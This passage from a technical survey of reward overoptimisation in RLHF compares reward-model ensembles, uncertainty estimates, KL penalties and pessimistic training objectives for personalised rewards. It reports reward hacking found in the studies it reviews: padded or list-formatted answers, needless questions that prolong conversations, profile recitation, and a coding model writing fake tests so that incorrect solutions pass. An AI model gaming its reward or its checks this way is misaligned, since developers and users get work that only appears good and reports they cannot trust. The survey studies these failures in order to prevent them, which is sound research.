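Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Since human labellers often disagree, they also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels flipped.

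Best-of-$n$ sampling chose among up to 12,500 answers to each question. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold score was higher than an average single model's by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean of its members' rewards, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

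Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this larger penalty considerably lowered the final gold score.

The team also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This is consistent with the policy exploiting the errors of individual members when trained on the mean. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little, as the formula for correlated errors predicts.

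The set-up favoured ensembles in one respect, because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. The labels therefore contained random mistakes but no systematic ones. When real labellers tend to prefer an answer for a bad reason, such as its length, every model in the ensemble can learn the same mistake.

### Different pretraining and the hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, used comparisons made by people and also tested whether ensemble members should differ in their pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage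 points.

The reward models differed when they were used to select summaries. When two of the largest each chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not. A reward model's choices improved the average summary by 2.21 points on its own scores, 1.96 points on the scores of models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points on the scores of models from other runs. A developer who checked a result only with models from the same run would therefore miss about half of the overestimate that models from other runs reveal.

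Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also selected better summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% when it used the mean score of five with different pretraining seeds.

The gap was larger in reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger reward model's scores for an assistant trained for helpfulness using the smallest reward models. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, and a lower KL weight let the policy move further from the reference model.

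| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns show overoptimisation, but it starts later and does less damage when the ensemble's members have different pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models, this ensemble's score was still rising at a weight of 0.01. The choice of rule mattered less than the seeds, and the mean usually matched or beat the conservative rules. In the bottom right cell, for example, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64.

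These scores may be too favourable because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluations using Google's PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues also describe five behaviours that even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed to prevent. The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. The Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

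The members had all learned to reward the same features. In the example with the length bonus, all three members reward length, but by different amounts, so their scores diverge as answers get longer. With a variance penalty of weight 0.5, the highest-scoring answer would be 7,500 words long. Taking the minimum of the three scores would not limit length, since even the lowest score rises by 0.4 with every 100 words.

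This explains much of the difference between the two papers' conclusions. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles combined with a small KL penalty prevent overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. A personalised reward learned from people's choices is closer to the setting Eisenstein and colleagues studied.

### Cheaper ensembles and calibration

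Five full reward models cost five times as much to train and run as one. *RewardUQ* compares four cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty:

- **Several heads:** one fixed language model feeds several small output networks, and only these networks differ.
- **LoRA adapters:** each member adds its own small set of trained weights to a shared model (LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation).
- **Dropout:** the program scores a response several times with different parts of one model randomly switched off.
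- **A Bayesian linear head:** a formula calculates the uncertainty of a single output layer, which is larger for responses with features that few comparisons covered.

The team trained these reward models on up to 273,000 comparisons, using base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. They also checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. If a calibrated model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 preferences, about 70 of those predictions are correct.

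They also put an interval around each score and counted a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. With one standard deviation on either side, the hack that fools two members in the earlier example has an interval from 0.36 to 2.38. This overlaps the good answer's interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so the prediction is wrong but not confident. The hack that fools all three has an interval from 1.8 to 2.0, so the prediction is confident and wrong.

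No method was consistently best. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, particularly for methods that keep the base model fixed. These did much better with a base model already trained extensively as a reward model than with a general language model. In the two base models examined most closely, all the methods were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap of less than 0.1 between predicted and observed probabilities.

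*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so it does not show which method best resists reward hacking. Calibration on a fixed set of answers may not hold once a policy starts writing answers that exploit the reward. Starting every ensemble member from the same well-trained reward model could also make their errors more alike, as Eisenstein and colleagues found when members shared a pretraining run. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. This may be because heads on a fixed model all receive the same features, including any misleading ones.

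Ensemble members from different model families might be more diverse. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies learned to raise their scores from a small Qwen judge by writing long replies, asking needless clarifying questions and repeating themselves. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was too expensive to use in training. But Claude is also much more capable than the Qwen judge, so its ability, rather than its model family, may explain the difference.

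### What to vary in a personalised reward

A personalised score can be wrong because the shared scorer misjudges a response or because the developer has misjudged the user. An ensemble of scorers fine-tuned with different seeds does little to reveal a mistake about the user if every scorer receives the same mistaken profile.

| What differs between members | Errors it can reveal | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
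| The shared scorer | Errors in features that affect many users | Several scorings of each response, but no extra models as users join |
| The user vector, drawn several times from a distribution | Uncertainty about this user | Several scorings, or several weighted sums if the reward is factorised |
| The user's past choices, resampled | Dependence on a few of the user's answers | A new estimate of the profile for each member and user |

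Giving each user five full reward models would require five million models for a million users. With reward factorisation, five sets of six weights are only 30 numbers per user, but calculating them still takes time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fitting the weights once for a million users would take more than 30 hours. Five fits would take more than 150 hours on the same hardware, and the developer would have to repeat them as users' choices accumulated. An encoder network that calculates a profile in a single pass takes less than ten minutes for a million users.

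Ensemble members trained on resamples of a user's choices can also agree when those choices are ambiguous. Suppose a user has answered ten questions, and in every one the more detailed response also referred more to the user's life, by the same amount. A program that fits a weight for each feature and keeps the weights small will make them equal in every resample, such as $(0.5,\,0.5)$, $(0.7,\,0.7)$ and $(0.4,\,0.4)$. If one new response adds two units of personal reference and another adds one unit of detail, every member scores the first twice as high, although the user's answers don't show which feature the user likes.

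One possible remedy is to keep each member's weights close to their own random starting point during training, as *RewardUQ* does with its head ensembles. The results might then be $(0.9,\,0.1)$, $(0.5,\,0.9)$ and $(1.2,\,-0.4)$. These weights have the same sums as before, so they fit the ten answers equally well. But the personal response now scores 0.2, 1.8 and −0.8, which shows that the developer does not know whether the user likes personal references. To find out, the next survey question could offer a detailed response without personal references.

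Agreement between ensemble members can also be misleading when the user's profile is a list of past choices in the scorer's prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that scorers make little use of which answers the user liked. If so, members given different samples of a user's history might agree for that reason alone.

Zhu and colleagues observed language models habitually reciting the user's profile, which likely exploits an error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble. Five reward models trained on the same preference pairs would probably all reward this habit. Using different seeds would not correct the error, but adding pairs in which only the rejected answer mentions the user's interests might.

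### Differences in taste are not uncertainty

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Users also disagree with each other because they want different things, and more data does not reduce that disagreement. A developer who penalises both kinds of disagreement will penalise answers for suiting only some users.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive. The identity of the person choosing is one example. Their method gives each response a distribution of scores, for instance a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ is

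$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ means that the value of a response depends heavily on the hidden context. It does not mean that data are scarce, and Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread can remain even with unlimited data.

They tested the method on a dataset in which labellers had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model was not given the standard used for each pair. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the two together. The lower value for the combined data showed that the method had detected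 the mix of standards.

One of their examples shows the danger for personalisation. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant is worth −0.1 to 80% of users and 5 to the other 20%. The average value is 0.92 and the variance is 4.16, so a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 lowers the score to −1.16. The chatbot would learn not to mention the grant, even to a student whose profile records a low income and who would certainly benefit.

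Standard statistics separates the two kinds of disagreement. Let $r_i(x,y\mid z)$ be member $i$'s score for a user with profile $z$. The total variance over members and profiles is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_i\, r_i(x,y\mid z)\big]}_{\text{members disagree about the same user}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}_i\, r_i(x,y\mid z)\big)}_{\text{users differ}}$$

If the developer knows the user's profile, only the first term is a reason for caution. If the developer has only a few of the user's answers, $z$ should range over the profiles that fit those answers. The second term then measures uncertainty about this user, and it shrinks as the user answers more questions. Before the user has answered any, it is as large as the differences in the whole population. A response that nobody dislikes might be a safe start, but asking the user a question would provide the missing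 information.

A developer might train each ensemble member on a different group of annotators to make the members diverse. The members would then disagree partly because the groups have different tastes, and the developer could mistake this disagreement for reward-model error. If the combined score were the minimum of the members' scores, training would favour answers acceptable to every group over answers tailored to each user.

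Penalising hidden context can still be useful when every standard applies to every user, as with helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Using average scores, one version of their method scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of these prompts. This fell to 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each distribution (the 1st percentile), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. The method's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% with either score, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. They did not train a policy on the 1st-percentile scores.

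### Variational reward factorisation

The method of Lee and colleagues, published in April 2026, adds a measure of uncertainty to reward factorisation. It represents each user by a normal distribution in a space with 64 dimensions. The centre represents the user's preferences, and the spread represents how uncertain they are. An encoder turns each of the user's past comparisons into a separate normal distribution, and the program multiplies these together. In each dimension, the user's spread $\sigma_u$ follows from the spreads $\sigma_i$ of the individual comparisons:

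$$\sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Four comparisons, each with a spread of 1, give the user's distribution a spread of 0.5. The program then measures how far this distribution is from those of several shared preference styles, each with its own base reward, and gives more weight to the nearer styles.

Lee and colleagues intend the spread to reflect both scarce data and varied tastes. One user with three consistent comparisons had a spread of 0.75. Another user, with ten comparisons across five styles, had a spread of 0.56, higher than that of a third user whose ten comparisons were concentrated on two styles. The formula uses only the individual spreads of the comparisons, so it does not respond to contradictions between them. The difference between the two users with ten comparisons must therefore come from the spreads that the encoder gave to each comparison.

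The training objective also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty by making a prediction less confident when the base rewards disagree about a pair of responses. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two base rewards, which put the score gap between two responses at 3 and −1. The average gap of 1 would normally mean a 73% preference for the first response, but the method reduces this to 65%. It makes the same reduction whether the developer is unsure which style the user likes or knows that the user values both equally. The resulting variance can therefore reflect a user's mixed tastes as well as epistemic uncertainty, and subtracting it from the reward could penalise users for those tastes.

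In a test on simulated users with very different preferences, each method received about nine comparisons from each new user. Variational reward factorisation then predicted 95.1% of the new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a shared reward model and 81.1% for the reward factorisation of Shenfeld and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 94.4% for users in its training data, so most of its errors on new users came from estimating their weights. On two datasets of real people's choices, the advantage of variational reward factorisation was much smaller, at about 62% to 63% accuracy compared with 60% to 61% for a shared reward model. Calibration improved on most datasets, and on PRISM the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 0.084 to 0.027.

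Lee and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. In the test closest to this, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each question in different styles, and each reward model selected one. GPT-5.1 then used the user's profile to compare each selection with the shared reward model's, and variational reward factorisation won more often than the other personalised methods. Eight ordinary answers are unlikely to include one that seriously exploits a reward model, so the result shows that the method selects well but not that it would resist reward hacking if a policy were trained against it.

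### Ensembles in personalised dialogue training

A brief literature search found no experiment with a reward-model ensemble in reinforcement learning for personalised dialogue, although one may exist. The CURIO teaching task would suit such an experiment. Researchers could replace its single classifier with five from different model families and use the lowest of their confidence scores as the teacher's reward. The teacher would then gain nothing by misleading only one classifier. But if all five treated the teacher's own words as evidence about the student, the teacher could still make them all confident by insisting on hands-on lessons.

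An ensemble also can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes reward hacking as a major obstacle to training personalised dialogue agents. An agent may ask pointless repeated questions or refuse to let a conversation end, because longer conversations earn more reward. In the paper's method, a simulated user predicts at each turn how likely the conversation is to end, and the agent is immediately rewarded based on that prediction. Comparing several separately trained predictors could reveal a mistake that only one of them makes. But if the pointless questions do keep users talking, accurate predictors will all predict that the conversation is likely to continue.

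The same limit applies to rewards based on approval. Five accurate predictors of Meta's heart reactions would all have learned to favour farewells, and their close agreement would have made the score look reliable.

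## Conservative training objectives

When developers can't tell where a reward is wrong, they can make training follow it less closely. A conservative objective either limits how far the policy moves from the reference model or lowers the reward where there is little data to support it. Both approaches reduce reward hacking, but they also favour answers that suit the average user, so much of the loss in personalisation falls on people with unusual tastes.

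### The best policy under a KL penalty

A little algebra turns the KL-penalised objective for one prompt into a simpler form:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

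$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which makes $\pi^{*}$ the best policy. $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the products to sum to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta=1$, 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$ and 148 when $\beta=0.2$.

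Suppose a user likes a style that the reference model uses in 10% of its answers. Another 89.9% are in an average style, and the remaining 0.1% contain a hack, such as a closing note that praises the answer. The proxy reward is 0 for the average style, 1 for the user's style and 2 for the hack.

| Policy | Average style | User's preferred style | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
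| Best policy, $\beta=1$ | 76% | 23% | 0.6% |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.2$ | 2% | 39% | 58% |

A strong penalty prevents the hack, but three-quarters of this user's answers are still in the average style. With a weak penalty, most answers contain the hack. The preferred style is most common at a $\beta$ of about 0.29, where it accounts for 62% of answers and the hack appears in 19%.

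The choice of $\beta$ gets worse when a user's preferred style is rarer. If the reference model used that style in only 1% of its answers, no value of $\beta$ would raise its share above 14%. A user who likes the average style would get it 96% of the time at $\beta=1$, if the reward model scored that style 1 and the alternative 0. Using the same penalty for everyone therefore treats users very unequally, even when the reward model scores their preferred styles correctly.

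*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a response zero probability, but a dialect that the reference model almost never writes would need a very large reward to become common. The exponential also explains why a KL penalty fails against very large errors, as Kwa and colleagues proved. If the hack in the example scored 10, it would make up 95% of answers even at $\beta=1$.

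### An early test on chatbot users

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a KL penalty to train chatbots on people's reactions. They had collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies from conversations with more than 40 earlier chatbots. The reward combined signs of enjoyment, including positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter (measured by counting each "ha"), with a bonus for asking questions. The reward was the same for every user, so the chatbots were not personalised.

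The team used Q-learning on these stored conversations alone. At each step, the algorithm estimates the future reward of 20,000 possible next words and favours the highest estimate. As in best-of-$n$ sampling, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. A program that learns only from stored data can't hold new conversations that might reveal the error.

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first, KL control, penalised the model for diverging from a reference model trained to imitate ordinary dialogue. The second was a lower bound on future reward, which they obtained by making several estimates with dropout and keeping the lowest. When the estimates varied widely, the lowest was well below the average, so the algorithm avoided words whose value it could not estimate reliably.

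Ninety people then talked to the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The chatbots' total ratings were between 10.6 and 11.9 out of 35 without KL control and between 14.0 and 14.7 with it, a statistically significant improvement. The dropout bound did not help on its own, since the total was 11.9 without it and 11.1 with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

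The chatbot trained without the KL penalty hacked its reward by asking a question on every turn and always using the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The KL-controlled chatbots became more polite and cheerful while still writing plausible sentences. In a separate comparison of chatbots trained with KL control on one reward each, the one trained only to ask questions came second of eight in total ratings, so the penalty had made an easily hacked reward fairly harmless.

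The KL-controlled chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but people did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to rewards that missed much of what makes a good conversation. The KL penalty kept training from ruining the chatbot but could not make up for what the rewards missed. All these chatbots were poor by current standards, with quality ratings of at most 2.6 out of 7, so a policy could gain little useful behaviour by moving further from the starting model.

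### Safety by standing still

A KL penalty can also stop a policy from improving. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems. The training program had a deliberate flaw that gave the model full marks if it wrote its own test function and that function ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing earned as much as a correct solution.

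The team evaluated each model under four system prompts, including the one used in training and one that explicitly prohibited hacking. The table shows the results averaged over these prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions with a fake test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
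| With a KL penalty only on the default prompt | 44.2% | Less than 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hack but kept less than a fifth of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it worked largely by preventing useful change. The figure of less than a fifth is rough, because the full gain was only about five percentage points and accuracy under some prompts varied by five or six points between training runs. Zhao and colleagues also report results for only one penalty weight, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the gain.

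The last row shows a method that Zhao and colleagues call persona-preserving regularisation. The policy trains under one system prompt, and the penalty applies only to its answers without any system prompt. The policy can therefore change freely under the training prompt as long as its behaviour without a prompt stays much the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this makes the hack rarer in every setting, so it seldom occurs during reinforcement learning and is seldom reinforced.

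A developer could adapt this method by training with user profiles in the prompt and penalising changes only when the profile is absent. This might stop a habit learned for some users from spreading to the rest, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar case by training Qwen to mention goblins under one prompt. With the penalty, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. The training examples in that experiment contained the habit, whereas in the coding experiment the model had to discover the hack.

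The method may do little against profile recitation, because a model could learn to recite every profile it receives without changing its answers when it has no profile. Nobody appears to have tested this.

How the policy reaches its final state also matters. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy and continue training. In theory, $k$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$ lead to the same optimal policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Two rounds at $\beta=1$ would raise the user's preferred style from 23% to 44%, with the hack at 3%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms that the proxy rewards are similar, but reports a significantly higher true reward with the resets. The formula for $\pi^{*}$ can't explain this difference, so two policies with the same proxy reward may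 not serve users equally well.

Even a well-chosen penalty leaves the reward's errors in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason, and recommends correcting the reward first. It also notes that some recent large-scale training on reasoning problems works without any KL penalty. That training uses rewards based on fixed rules, which are not available for personal taste.

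### Training on a lower bound

Pessimistic training uses a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the best estimate. Suppose the reward model scores a familiar good answer at 1.0, give or take 0.2, and a strange answer at 2.0, give or take 1.5. Ordinary training favours the strange answer, but pessimistic training compares the lower bounds, 0.8 and 0.5, and favours the familiar one.

A short argument shows why this helps. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the estimated reward, $V(y)$ the true reward and $w(y)$ the margin of error, and suppose that every true reward lies within its margin. If $\hat y$ has the highest lower bound and $y'$ is any other response, then

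$$V(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-w(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y')-w(y')\;\ge\;V(y')-2w(y')$$

The chosen response can be worse than $y'$ by at most twice the margin of error for $y'$, or $2w(y')$. Pessimism therefore guarantees a result nearly as good as a very good answer if the data give a precise estimate for that answer, however little is known about the bad ones. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimate, $\hat y$, has a weaker guarantee, because it can fall short of $y'$ by as much as $w(y')+w(\hat y)$, and $w(\hat y)$ is often large.

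Researchers express the same difference in terms of coverage, meaning how often the data contain the responses that a policy would give. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure how well the data cover a good policy $\pi^{\circ}$ by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y\frac{\pi^{\circ}(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

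where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a response in the data is $y$. Lower values mean better coverage. If the data contain the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the reference model, a policy that always uses the preferred style has a $C$ of $1/0.1=10$. A policy that always uses the hack has a $C$ of 1,000.

In this example, pessimistic methods need enough data for $C=10$, because the data only has to cover the good policy. Methods without pessimism can need enough for $C=1{,}000$, the value for the worst-covered policy, since otherwise they may score the hack as a good answer. But pessimistic methods still need examples of what the user likes. If the preferred style made up 1% of the data, $C$ would be 100, and the guarantee would require ten times as much data.

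### Lower bounds from a reward model's last layer

A reward model's last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of features, much like reward factorisation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this layer to estimate uncertainty without training several reward models. For a response with features $e$, the margin of error is

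$$w=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e}$$

Here $M$ records how strongly the preference data represent each feature, and $b$ sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose $M$ has entries of 100 for practical detail and 4 for personal references, with no overlap between the two features. The margin is then $0.1b$ for one unit of detail and $0.5b$ for one unit of personal reference.

Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy on the worst set of weights within the margin of error:

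$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy generates $y$, the weights $\phi$ stay within a fixed distance of their estimates, and $y_0$ is an acceptable answer used for comparison. Subtracting the score of $y_0$ avoids penalising the policy for uncertain features that its answers share with acceptable ones.

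AdvPO also uses one worst case for all responses instead of a separate one for each. Suppose nobody knows whether users like jokes, and the policy uses a joking tone half the time and an equally strong serious tone the other half. Separate worst cases would penalise the joking answers as if users hated jokes and the serious ones as if users loved them. No single set of weights can fit both assumptions. Under any one set, the effects of the two tones offset each other, so the uncertainty cancels in the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

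The theory assumes an infinitely wide network and comparison answers with a positive average true reward. It doesn't require the data to cover every response, but the margins are narrow only for features in the preference data. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score fell during ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO.

The team also trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the results. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. Part of that lead came from the good human summaries AdvPO used as references. When PPO used the same summaries, AdvPO won only 55% and lost 39%. The published percentages would fit a test of 100 summaries, where a 16-point lead could be due to chance. On a general assistant dataset, with reference answers of mixed quality, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with PPO, lost 20% and tied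 the rest.

The choice of data for $M$ matters for personalisation, because data from all users could give a narrow margin for a feature even when one user's choices provide no evidence about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures uncertainty by how far a response's features are from those of the supervised model's typical answers. This can catch strange hacks, but a style that only a few users like may be just as far from the typical answers.

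### One reward for people of different reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply pessimism to best-of-$n$ sampling. Their policy selects the candidate with the highest lower bound:

$$\hat r(x,y)-q\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^{\top}S\,\phi(x,y)}{n}}$$

The features $\phi$ come from a pretrained language model, $S$ measures the uncertainty of their weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The theory guarantees that the loss compared with the best candidate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the best answers well, even if they don't cover every possible answer.

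The word "heterogeneous" in the title refers to differences in how reliably annotators choose the higher-scoring answer. The model estimates one reward for everybody and multiplies the score gap between two answers by a number that depends on the annotator's traits, such as age and experience with language models. A larger number means that the annotator chooses the higher-scoring answer more consistently, and a negative number means that the annotator tends to choose the lower-scoring one. The model therefore treats disagreement as poor judgement. If most people like concise answers and one group prefers detailed ones, the model would classify that group as unreliable instead of giving them detail.

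Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, holding back a fifth for testing. They then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with another reward model. Pessimism raised the average score in all five comparisons with ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling, for example from 244.3 to 249.7 with 128 candidates. Across four versions of the selection rule, it raised the score in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were small, and the results come without margins of error.

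Such bounds are wide. In the same paper, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. That interval came from tens of thousands of comparisons, so ten comparisons from one user can't support a useful bound over the same 2,048 features. A personal bound would have to use a few shared features, as reward factorisation does.

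*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proves that pessimism improves on best-of-$n$ sampling, though in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

### Pessimism without a reward model

DPO uses the formula for $\pi^{*}$ in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

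The last term is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can then fit the policy's probabilities to people's choices without a separate reward model. But the policy still implies a reward, and that reward can be wrong for responses outside the data.

Barla and colleagues address this with a method called PEPO. They split the preference data into separate parts, train a policy on each with a slightly cautious version of DPO, and combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and of 50%, 45% and 5%. The lowest values are 50%, 20% and 5%, which add up to 75%. After rescaling, the combined policy gives the responses 67%, 27% and 7%, so the one that only one policy liked becomes rare. (The full method first adjusts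 each policy's probabilities to make them comparable.)

The theory covers finite sets of prompts and responses. It guarantees good results if the data cover one good policy, and the developer doesn't need to know which model generated the responses. But the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the theory gives no usable estimate of how much data a language model would need.

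Barla and colleagues trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how often each beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell considerably, while with PEPO it rose and levelled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic methods.

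Splitting the data into two or three parts was enough. Using more parts made two of the models worse because each policy had less data. This is a serious problem for a personalised version, since a user with ten choices would contribute only three or four to each of three policies. Splitting the whole population's data instead would mainly reveal uncertainty about patterns that users share.

### How much to deduct

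The methods so far leave the developer to decide how much uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues derive an answer by imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a KL penalty for departing from the developer's beliefs. The result is an effective reward, which replaces the ordinary score in training:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

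The average runs over the possible values of the reward, for example the scores from an ensemble. A large $\beta$ gives nearly the mean score and a small $\beta$ nearly the minimum, so changing $\beta$ moves the formula between two of the rules for combining ensembles. In the earlier example, a hack that fooled two of three reward models had scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, while a good answer had 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. At $\beta=5$, the effective rewards are 1.30 for the hack and 1.10 for the good answer. At $\beta=1$, they are 1.00 and 1.10, so the good answer scores higher.

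If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Weakening the KL penalty then automatically increases the deduction for uncertainty. In principle, this could resolve the dilemma with the user's preferred style. Without this deduction, the hack made up 58% of answers at $\beta=0.2$. If the hack's reward of 2 has a standard deviation of 1, the deduction lowers its effective reward to −0.5, and the hack practically disappears.

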